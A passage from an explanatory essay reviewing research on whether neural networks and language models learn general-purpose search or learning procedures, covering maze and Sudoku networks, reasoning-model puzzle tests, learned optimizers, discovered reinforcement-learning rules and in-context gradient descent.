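| 1 vote (take the first answer) | 1 in 1,000 | about 10^-456 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The system completed the puzzle without error. Errors in individual votes weren't entirely independent, however, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting before the right answer was far enough ahead.

Splitting the task into single moves makes voting affordable. Two responses count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly. If each response had to contain 10,000 moves, almost none would be error-free, and the whole task would cost over ten thousand times as much according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

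The researchers supplied the decomposition. They made each step one move and put this strategy in every request: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disc, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This determines every move, so a program of a few lines could follow it, and the model had nothing to search for. The model had no subgoals either, since the strategy doesn't mention smaller towers.

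Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means coming up with a plan, from execution, and they designed the experiment to test only execution. They also report that models asked to solve the puzzle without being given a strategy most often suggest the one used in the experiment. The models could therefore probably have supplied it themselves, though they might only be recalling it, since the puzzle is famous.

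A smaller experiment in the same paper let the model decide how to split the problem. The task was to multiply two numbers of five or six digits each. One group of agents proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The system then applied the same procedure to each part, down to a fixed depth, and also used voting to choose the answers. With enough votes, it got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is much closer to what GPS and Soar were meant to do, because the system chose its own subproblems and applied the same procedure to them. However, long multiplication is one of the best-known decompositions, and the model had certainly seen it in training. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split into such small steps, or for which finding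 the right split would take too much computation.

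## Does spending more computation on harder instances show generality?

A search has to work longer when the solution is harder to find, whether or not it splits the problem into parts. A table that stores whole routes through a maze does not, since every answer takes one lookup. This suggests a test: give a process harder instances and see whether it does more work. The test runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

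- Growth with size: the process does more work on larger instances.
- Adaptation to difficulty: among instances of the same size, it does more work on the harder ones.
- Gain from computation: if it may work longer, it solves more.

### Two mazes of equal size

Iterative deepening is a simple search that checks every path of at most one move, then starts again with every path of at most two moves, and so on until a path reaches the goal. Both of these mazes have nine cells, start at A and end at I.

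```
Branching maze        Winding maze
+---+---+---+         +---+---+---+
| A   B   C |         | A   B   C |
+   +   +   +         +---+---+   +
| D | E | F |         | D   E   F |
+   +---+---+         +   +---+---+
| G   H   I |         | G   H   I |
+---+---+---+         +---+---+---+
```

The solution takes four moves in the branching maze and eight in the winding one. The table shows how many paths the search checks at each limit when it doesn't double back.

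| Limit on moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching maze | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | | | | | 26 |
| Winding maze | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

The two mazes are the same size, so the extra work on the winding maze is adaptation to difficulty. The search also solves more when it is allowed more computation. With a budget of 30 checks it solves only the branching maze, and with 50 it solves both. The difference is small because these mazes have few junctions. With three choices at every step, a solution five steps deep takes up to 542 checks and one ten steps deep up to about 133,000.

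### Narrow programs that pass

Working longer on harder instances is not enough to show that a program searches, let alone that its search is general-purpose. Insertion sort orders a list by taking the numbers one at a time and moving each back past any larger ones. Ten numbers already in order take 9 comparisons, ten in reverse order take 45, and twenty in reverse order take 190. Stopping the program early leaves the list only partly sorted. Insertion sort therefore satisfies all three claims, but it can only sort. The recursive Hanoi program also takes about twice as long for each added disc, and it never compares alternatives.

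Whether spending more computation on harder instances is necessary depends on the range of instances. For any limited collection, someone can do all the searching in advance and store the answers, as in the 72-row route table. Training can do something similar, called amortization. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation on every input of a given size, however hard the input is.

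A fixed amount of computation stops being enough as instances grow. In many maze-solving networks, each layer combines only neighbouring pixels, so information travels one pixel per layer, and a 20-layer network can't relate a start to a goal 100 pixels away. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) reports that networks of a given depth did best on small mazes and worst on large ones. A process that has to handle instances of any size needs a way to compute for longer on larger ones.

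### Deep thinking networks

A recurrent network can spend more computation on harder instances because it applies the same block of layers repeatedly and can repeat it more times after training. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 9 × 9 mazes and tested them on 13 × 13 mazes. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with the 20 repetitions used in training, and over 70% with five more. They solved more than 97% of mazes of the training size with 20 repetitions, and extra repetitions did not improve this.

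These networks could not go much further because their answers got worse when they ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The network received a fresh copy of the maze at every repetition, so the original problem was always available to it. During training, it also had to continue from partial solutions produced after a random number of repetitions, so it could not learn steps that work only at a particular repetition.

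After training on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 repetitions, the new networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes, where the older ones failed completely. They solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes, using about 2,000 repetitions. In 20 of the 100 mazes at that size, they got only one pixel out of 166,464 wrong.

This apparently strong evidence of a learned search comes only from mazes with no loops and only one way out of the start. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) retested one of the 2022 networks with these two features changed. With 3,000 repetitions, the network solved all the mazes of the original kind they tried, up to 99 × 99. When the start could have several ways out, its success on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. When the mazes had loops, its success fell sharply, and running it for more than 30 repetitions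 made no difference.

Its answers matched those of a method called dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. Dead-end filling blocks off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the route remains. In the branching maze, it would block E and F, then C, then B, and leave A-D-G-H-I. It never compares routes, and if the maze has a loop, the whole loop stays in the answer. The match isn't perfect, since dead-end filling still works when the start has several ways out.

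The network could solve mazes with more than a hundred times the area of its training mazes, but it failed on mazes with just a few loops. It used more computation on larger mazes, and benefited from doing so, only within one narrow kind of maze. Adding even a small share of looped mazes to the training data greatly improved its performance on mazes with loops, but not on larger mazes.

### Small recursive reasoners

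Sudoku separates difficulty from size better than mazes do, because every standard puzzle has 81 cells. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, and a small recurrent network called HRM. HRM learned from 1,000 puzzles and their rearrangements and solved 55% of the test puzzles.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose network has only two layers. TRM keeps a draft answer and working notes, and updates both repeatedly. It solved 87% of the Sudokus with about 5 million parameters. In training, a stopping rule ended work on a puzzle once the network had solved it, and training moved on to another. In testing, TRM always ran all 16 rounds, so the amount of computation did not depend on a puzzle's difficulty.

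Running such networks for longer has had mixed results. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) found that the score of a version of TRM peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation, then fell to 58.1% after 1,872 as the network began to overwrite correct digits. Their variant, InfiLoop, learns how much of each update to accept. Its score rose from 86.5% after 936 layers to 90.9% after 1,872 and 92.7% after 24,960.

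Despite this decline, TRM reached 83.7% after 24,960 layers in a longer test by Li and colleagues. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) also cites work in which running TRM far beyond its training length kept raising its success on hard Sudokus.

Li and colleagues also sorted the puzzles by the number of empty cells, a rough measure of difficulty, and gave each network 1,872 layers.

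| Empty cells | InfiLoop | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 100% | 95.8% |
| 55 | 93.4% | 84.2% |
| 60 | 59.5% | 36.0% |

A rise in accuracy with more computation isn't enough to tell us what the computation does. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from one round to the next. But on a single hard puzzle, the error typically stays flat for many rounds, then either drops suddenly to zero or never does. They interpret the rounds as repeated guesses. HRM could even fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it often reached the right answer and then changed it. Adding easier puzzles to the training fixed these failures, and combining that with many more guesses per puzzle raised HRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 96.9%.

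The value of the extra rounds also depends on the task. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that HRM kept correcting Sudoku cells over 16 rounds, while its answers to 30 × 30 mazes changed little after the first update.

### A solver that didn't use its search

In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) built a Sudoku solver around search and found that the search made no difference to which puzzles it solved. The solver keeps a set of possible digits for every cell, and a network deletes digits it classifies as impossible. If a cell still has several possible digits, the solver picks one and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it tries something else. An exact checker rejects wrong grids, so the solver gives either a correct answer or none.

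Komissarov ran one trained network with six versions of the search to measure what the search contributed. After a contradiction, the solver either restarted the puzzle or went back to its last choice and excluded it. It chose the next cell at random, by a standard rule that favours cells with the fewest possible digits, or by a learned rule. The versions that went back also shared a list of grids the checker had rejected.

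On 180 puzzles of 6 × 6 cells with 20 clues, all six versions solved every puzzle, usually in one round. On 180 harder puzzles with 14 clues, all six solved the same 137, whether they were allowed 5, 15 or 60 rounds. Going back and remembering rejected grids didn't solve any more puzzles, but it cut the number of wrong grids the solver completed from 74,864 to 50.

Komissarov then ran the network just once on each harder puzzle and checked whether it had deleted a digit that the solution needed.

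| After a single pass | Solver succeeds | Solver fails |
|---|---|---|
| All needed digits remain | 137 | 0 |
| A needed digit is gone | 0 | 43 |

The solver never restores a deleted digit, so a wrong deletion in the first pass always causes failure. Surprisingly, no puzzle that got through the first pass without a wrong deletion failed during the search, as the zero in the top right shows. Two more training runs gave the same split. On the puzzles with 20 clues, a single pass filled in every blank cell, which left nothing to search.

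Based on this diagnosis, Komissarov ran the network on eight randomly relabelled copies of each puzzle and kept any digit that survived in at least one copy. The digits in a Sudoku are only names, so exchanging all the 3s and 5s, for example, gives an equivalent puzzle. With this change, the solver solved all 180 harder puzzles without retraining. Running eight identical copies instead left all 43 bad deletions in place, so the extra computation helped by cancelling the network's biases rather than by searching.

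Relabelling during training also worked. On 9 × 9 puzzles with 25 clues, it raised the number solved from at most 1 of 180 to 173 or 174, and the network still filled in about 95% of the blank cells in its first pass.

Search did matter when the solver had to colour a random graph of 40 nodes with three colours, starting from a blank graph. Swapping colours turns one solution into another, so any node can have any colour in some solution. The solver therefore can't rule out any colours at first and has to choose. Going back after a contradiction beat starting again by 2.9 percentage points on average over three training runs. The solver still coloured only 36% of the easiest graphs and none of those with an average of 3.5 or more connections per node, while an ordinary backtracking program typically needed about a millisecond.

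Twelve times as much search raised success from zero to 1.9% on graphs with four connections per node. Training on four times as many example solutions raised it to 15.2%, although Komissarov tried this on only one set of graphs with one training run.

Komissarov limits the conclusion to puzzles with many clues. There are only about fifty essentially different 6 × 6 Sudoku grids, so every 6 × 6 test solution was a rearrangement of one in the training data, though the 9 × 9 test had no such overlap. A conventional solver typically needed no guesses on the 6 × 6 puzzles and three on the 9 × 9 ones, so neither set could show much about long searches. AI agents designed and ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Komissarov's direction. A separately written checker agreed with the original on all 25,231 grids it examined.

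### When models write less on harder puzzles

Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, can vary how long they work on a problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several of these models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used increasingly large versions of four puzzles: Towers of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a checkers puzzle and a river-crossing puzzle.

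Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, although most were far below their length limits. This drop in length was strongest in o3-mini. Putting the solution method for Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a basic scaling limit. If so, the models stop adapting to difficulty on the instances where a search would need the most computation.

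*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the design of the tests. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so stopping early is a sensible response. Models still scored zero for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism of the tests.

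Lawsen also objected that the solutions to larger puzzles were too long for the token limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc Hanoi puzzle, but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. Some models wrote that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always gave a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

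This reply explains only part of the result. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models' accuracy collapsed with fewer than nine discs, when the full solution still fits well within the token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for Hanoi and found that no answer was cut off, so the limit wasn't the main obstacle. The models may still have abbreviated their answers. Lawsen ran few trials, and a model can write the well-known Hanoi program from memory, so success at that isn't evidence of search either.

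Hanoi is a poor test of adaptation to difficulty because adding discs makes the solution longer without making each move harder to work out. Consistent with this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Hanoi puzzle but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and cautioned against comparing difficulty between puzzles.

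Later systems have solved much larger instances of two of the four puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on Blocksworld, in the comparison with planners, and the voting system of Meyerson and colleagues did so on Towers of Hanoi. The collapse in accuracy was therefore due to the models of early 2025 and the form of the test, not to a fixed limit of language models.

### What a better test would plot

A better test would plot success against computation at a fixed difficulty. A tester could group Sudokus of one size by how many guesses an exact solver needs, then draw a curve for each group. A lookup table would give flat lines, while a search would give rising curves, with harder groups needing more computation to reach the same success rate. Li and colleagues vary both computation and difficulty for Sudoku, but in separate charts. One varies computation over puzzles of mixed difficulty, and the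 other varies difficulty at a fixed amount of computation.

A success rate that rises with computation could still come from blind repetition. If each independent guess has a 10% chance of being right, ten guesses per puzzle solve 65% of the puzzles and 44 solve 99%. The tester therefore needs a comparison that uses the same amount of computation on fresh starts, like the restarting versions of Komissarov's solver. A process that uses what it learned from failed attempts should solve more puzzles than one that starts over each time.

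The tester would also have to draw these curves for several unrelated problem classes, such as Sudoku, route-finding and scheduling, using one process and changing only the problem and the goal. Insertion sort would produce a good curve for sorting but none for other problem classes. TRM and HRM need a separately trained network for each benchmark. Komissarov's solver used the same core code for Sudoku and graph colouring but a newly trained network for each, so good curves on both would be evidence for a general training method rather than for a general search inside one network.

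## Can a trained network acquire a general-purpose learning or search procedure?

In meta-learning, researchers train a network to do a training method's job, which is to learn a new task from that task's data.

Meta-learning has two loops. The inner loop runs a procedure on one task, such as adjusting an image classifier 1,000 times so that it learns to tell cats from dogs. The outer loop scores the result, changes the procedure slightly, and repeats this over many tasks.

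| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The classifier's weights | The rule for changing the weights |
| What it tries to improve | Performance on one task | The inner loop's results across many tasks |
| When it runs | For every new task | Once, in advance |

The inner loop searches the possible settings of the classifier's weights for one that gives a low loss, a measure of the classifier's errors. The standard hand-designed method, gradient descent, is very general because it works with any loss that changes smoothly with the weights. To test whether a learned procedure is comparably general, researchers can run it on tasks unlike any in the outer loop. Earlier tasks also helped OOPS with later ones, but Schmidhuber wrote its search procedure by hand.

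### Learned optimizers

For each weight in a network, the gradient measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Adam, a widely used optimizer, refines this formula using running averages of past gradients.

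A learned optimizer replaces the weight-update formula with a small network that takes in the gradient and other statistics and outputs the change to the weight. The same network handles every weight, so it can train models of any size.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was a very large attempt to build a general-purpose optimizer this way. Its per-weight network has only two hidden layers of four units each, because it has to run for every weight at every step. A larger network takes as input summary statistics for a whole block of weights, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and sets the parameters of the small networks for that block.

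The outer loop trained VeLO, a learned optimizer, by having it train image classifiers, language models and many other networks, including other learned optimizers, from start to finish. The loop tested random variations of VeLO and adjusted VeLO towards those that gave the networks a lower final loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam on all 83 tasks in a benchmark, even though Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task and had not tuned VeLO. It was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. But these tasks resembled the ones VeLO was trained on.

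Results on less similar tasks were mixed. VeLO did well at training object detectors, which its outer loop had not included. It did worse than tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and its performance declined in runs near or above 200,000 steps, the longest in its training. With one method for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, VeLO did worse than Adam. With another, the robot only learned to stand still.

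*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, a standard benchmark suite, leaving Adam and the other hand-designed optimizers at default settings. The table gives the seconds each optimizer took to reach a target, and a dash means it ran out of time. Training targets are measured on the data the model learns from, and validation targets on held-out data.

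| Task | Adam, training | VeLO, training | Adam, validation | VeLO, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 3,746 | – | 7,644 | – |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 5,817 | – | – | 5,728 |
| Classifying photographs | 48,341 | – | – | 62,587 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 9,277 | 13,215 | – | 8,779 |

The outer loop had selected VeLO for low training loss, but Adam reached a lower training loss on all four tasks. VeLO did better on held-out data. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it was worse at minimizing the training loss, which helps when a model would otherwise overfit, or fit its training data too closely.

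They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because a user has to enter the planned number of training steps in advance. When they entered three quarters of the full number, VeLO reached the training target for adverts but not the one for molecules.

Metz and colleagues had reported that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks. The two teams used different measures and different settings for Adam, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, Rezk and colleagues think VeLO may have done worse because the MLCommons tasks were less like the ones it was trained on. If so, the outer loop produced an optimizer for a broad family of tasks, and most of the original benchmark's tasks belonged to that family.

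### Cheaper optimizers and longer runs

Newer learned optimizers take far less compute to train and can work on tasks less like those they were trained on. *Celo2* (February 2026) describes an optimizer trained only on small image-classification networks, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. It reports strong results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in a run 25 times as long on a task 30,000 times as large. It also reports tests on Atari games.

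Learned optimizers have commonly been weak on long runs, because running the inner loop to the end takes a lot of computation and researchers often cut it short. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that this often leaves learned optimizers unable to compete with hand-designed ones. Their method devotes more of the outer loop's computation to the later stages where an optimizer fails, and uses hand-designed optimizers as teachers. It improved long runs on language and image models, and each optimizer took less than seven hours to train on one high-end chip.

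*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) reported an optimizer that was trained on 160-step classification tasks and then used to train language models for 250,000 steps. It beat Adam on one small language model and roughly matched it on another. On the larger BERT-Base, it matched Adam only when Adam handled the input and output layers. That left the learned optimizer with 85.1 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as in the largest model from its own training.

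These are large shifts in size, length and kind of data. However, learned optimizers rely heavily on the gradient, which a hand-designed algorithm, backpropagation, can compute for any new model and loss. The gradient shows which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the learned part only determines how to use this information. Some of a learned optimizer's generality therefore comes from backpropagation, so its success doesn't show that training produced a general method from scratch.

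### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually decide what an agent should predict, such as its future reward, and write the rule for learning from those predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes an early method that learned both in toy environments. The resulting rule also worked, to some extent, on Atari games.

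Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarize a much larger version, which they published in *Nature*. Each agent makes some predictions with no assigned meaning. A separate network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change its actions and predictions. The outer loop trains a large population of agents in different games and adjusts the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. Some of the predictions turned out to carry information about large upcoming rewards.

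Their first rule, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Their second, Disco103, also learned from ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and from 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, the rules did well in environments outside their training:

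| Environment | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ProcGen | Disco57 | Better than published methods |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Disco57 | Third place on a 2021 competition's leaderboard |
| Crafter | Disco103 | Human level |
| Sokoban | Disco103 | Close to the best published result |

In each case, a new agent learned the game from scratch under the fixed rule, so the rule transferred to new games even though each agent's skills were specific to one game. These are the best results so far for a learned rule that replaces the learning formula itself, although people still designed the agents' architecture and the general form of the updates.

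In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested Disco103 with much smaller agents, which read a short list of numbers instead of the screen and practised for 4 million steps. Gaspard also trained a new rule, GREMLIN, entirely on 16 games defined by randomly generated networks. The baseline was DQN, the hand-designed method from the earlier Atari comparison. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

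| Game | Used to train Disco103? | Disco103 | GREMLIN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | No | −97 | −227 | −82 |
| LunarLander | No | 94 | 47 | 188 |
| Breakout | Yes | 1.6 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | Yes | 220 | 178 | 297 |
| Qbert | Yes | 874 | 282 | 409 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 441 | 189 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six games, including both games that were new to it. Its advantage on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. Disco103 comes from training large agents on images, so the test changed the type of agent as well as the game. The test shows that a rule can transfer to difficult new games and still do worse than an older method on simple ones.

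GREMLIN did worse than DQN on all six games but better than the same rule before training, so training on random games with no human theme improved its ability to learn. On Acrobot, where an agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a given height, GREMLIN's agents almost always failed after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned to reach the goal after 4 million.

Disco103 learned from agents that played alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests it in teams, where the partner is also learning. In a short navigation experiment, training raised the team's score by 1.07. But when the trained agent worked with the untrained version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 lower than before training, so the team's improvement depended on the partner having changed too. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a hand-designed method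 that had been ahead in the shorter runs.

### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Learned optimizers and Disco103 change the weights of a model or agent. During in-context learning, a network's weights stay fixed, so it has to hold anything it learns about a new task in its temporary internal activity.

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. It measures how well one position matches each of the others, then adds up values from those positions in proportion to the matches. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on a line-fitting problem. The layer is linear, meaning that it uses the matches directly, without softmax, which standard attention uses to turn them into positive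 shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a network's input contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and the network must predict y for x = 3. The task is to fit a line y = w × x. The correct slope is w = 2, so the answer is 6.

Gradient descent can start from w = 0. With the average of half the squared errors as the loss, the gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 changes w to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3.

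An attention layer can get the same answer without computing a slope. It multiplies each example's x by the new x to get the match, then multiplies the match by the example's y:

| Example | Match with x = 3 | Value (y) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 24 |

The products add up to 30. The layer multiplies this by a fixed factor of 0.1, which is the learning rate divided by the number of examples, and gets 3.

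The layer also subtracts the fitted line's prediction from each example's y, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind applies the same calculation to these errors and gets (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) × 0.1 = 1.5. The prediction is now 4.5, the same as after a second step of gradient descent. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

If the examples came from a line with a slope of −7, the same layers would move towards −7, because nothing in them refers to a slope of 2. The network is therefore retargetable through its input within the class of line-fitting problems. von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for optimizers that arise inside a trained model. It is less clear whether a single step counts as search. Oliver Sourbut would probably object, as he did about matrix inversion, that the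 layer never compares one candidate with another.

### What trained networks do

A network that can implement gradient descent won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random line-fitting tasks with ten input numbers, using a new task each time. Its error came to match that of one gradient step exactly, and its predictions were nearly the same. The trained weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. This is unusually direct evidence of a learned procedure because the comparison covers the mechanism as well as the predictions.

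*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a reason for this result. It proves that one step of gradient descent is the best solution for a single linear attention layer in the setting it studies.

Deeper networks learn something better than plain gradient descent. If the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in another, a step small enough for the steep direction makes slow progress in the shallow one. von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers learn to correct for this. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. (Preconditioning means rescaling the steps differently in different directions.)

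von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Standard transformers use softmax and other components, and can also learn in context by copying: if A followed B earlier in the input, the network predicts A the next time B occurs. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reports that transformers can implement several standard fitting methods, but questions whether plain self-attention is suitable for in-context learning in general.

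The outer loop also limits what the inner loop can fit. With extra layers that transform the inputs, the networks could fit curves by computing features and then fitting a line to those. For example, a network that computes x² can fit y = 3x² as easily as a line. But the outer loop fixes which features are available, and if no combination of them suits a new task, more inner-loop steps won't help.

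### From memorized tasks to new ones

The networks in these experiments received a new task every time, so memorizing tasks was useless. Two other groups limited the number of training tasks and measured when networks began to solve new ones.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, define a general-purpose learning algorithm as one that learns on a wide range of tasks. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random mathematical transformation and randomly reassigned the labels, so that every 3 might have the label 7. A transformer received a sequence of images with their labels and had to label the next image. As the number of training tasks grew, its behaviour went through three phases:

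| Phase | Tasks from training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Good from the first image | Poor, however many examples it receives |
| Task identification | Improves with examples | Poor, however many examples it receives |
| General learning | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

The network does better after more examples in both the middle and last phases, but in the middle phase the examples only help it recognize which training task it is facing. A tester therefore needs unfamiliar tasks to tell the two phases apart.

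General learning required at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks. With that many, networks trained on scrambled digits could learn from quite different pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 99 examples, where random guessing would get 10%. "SGD" is an ordinary network that learns by gradient descent, and the LSTM is an older type of network with a small, fixed-size memory.

| Images | Transformer | LSTM | SGD |
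|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, newly scrambled | 74% | 25% | 70% |
| Clothing | 62% | 28% | 51% |
| Japanese characters | 53% | 18% | 38% |
| Colour photographs | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| House numbers | 15% | 11% | 10% |

The transformer learned faster than SGD from 99 examples on all five, so its learned procedure was useful beyond digits. The scores in the last two rows are low partly because it is hard to learn to classify such pictures from so few examples. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network already trained on photographs, accuracy on the colour photographs rose to about 45%, and the procedure still worked on many other kinds of image.

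The size of a network's temporary memory predicted how well it learned more accurately than its number of weights did. This fits the idea that the network stored what it learned from the examples in that memory. An ordinary classifier that received no examples could fit more tasks only in proportion to its size, and it never generalized to new ones.

Most training runs of this kind began with a long period of almost no progress, about 35,000 steps in one case. Using the same label assignment for part of each training batch removed the delay. The networks first memorized the repeated assignment and then learned to generalize, so some memorization can help a network start learning a general procedure.

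*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies line fitting, where it is possible to calculate exactly what a memorizing network and a general one should answer. The memorizing method assumes that the new task is one of the training tasks and weights each training task by how well it fits the examples. The general method, ridge regression, allows any slope but is slightly biased toward small ones.

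In the one-number example, suppose a network had trained only on slopes of 1 and 5. With the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, a network that memorized those slopes would assign almost all the probability to 1 and predict 3. Ridge regression would estimate a slope of about 1.90 and predict 5.7, close to the right answer of 6.

The actual tasks had eight input numbers and up to 16 examples:

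| Number of training tasks | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2^6 = 64 | Matches the memorizing method |
| 2^10 = 1,024 | Better than the memorizing method, worse than ridge regression |
| 2^15 = 32,768 | Matches ridge regression |

Longer training on the same tasks moved the network's answers towards the memorizing method when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15, and towards ridge regression when it was above. Above the threshold, memorizing would have given a lower training loss, which the outer loop was supposed to minimize, so Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours the more general solution. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold, which is consistent with their suspicion.

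The threshold number of tasks depends on the model and the input size. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and the threshold rose to about 2^15 with 16 input numbers and 2^16 with 32.

### Algorithm, selection or interpolation?

A network that solves a new task from examples might be running a general algorithm, selecting from procedures it learned in training, or interpolating between its training tasks. All three can give the same answers on tasks close to the training ones. They should differ under the following tests:

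| Test | General algorithm | Selection | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task midway between two training tasks | Solves it | Applies the stored solution that fits best | May solve it |
| A task far outside the training range | Solves it if the algorithm's settings still suit it | Fails unless a stored procedure happens to apply | Usually fails |
| Scrambled inputs or reassigned labels | Learns the new arrangement | Fails if it relies on familiar features | Fails if the arrangement is unlike the training ones |
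| More examples or a longer run | Can keep improving | Improves until it has chosen | Improves until it has found the best blend |

Raventós and colleagues ran the first test, using a task midway between two training tasks. A network trained on 2^5 tasks behaved like the memorizing method, while one trained on 2^15 tasks did as well as ridge regression. The second result rules out picking one task from a remembered list, but a network that smoothly blended remembered tasks could also succeed at the midpoint.

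To check whether the network was blending neighbouring tasks, the researchers compared it with a version of the memorizing method that also allowed tasks near the remembered ones. Even with the best amount of smoothing, this version did worse than the network. With 32 inputs, even 2^20 training tasks, about a million, are spread so thinly that few new tasks are close to any of them. As the number of inputs increased, the memorizing method became much worse, while the network stayed close to ridge regression. Blending is therefore an unlikely explanation for the network's performance.

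But the new tasks came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues changed this distribution, the networks learned the best method for the new one. So the network learned from the outer loop which lines to expect as well as how to fit them. This is evidence for a general algorithm for fitting lines like those in training, but it doesn't show what the network would do with a different relationship between x and y.

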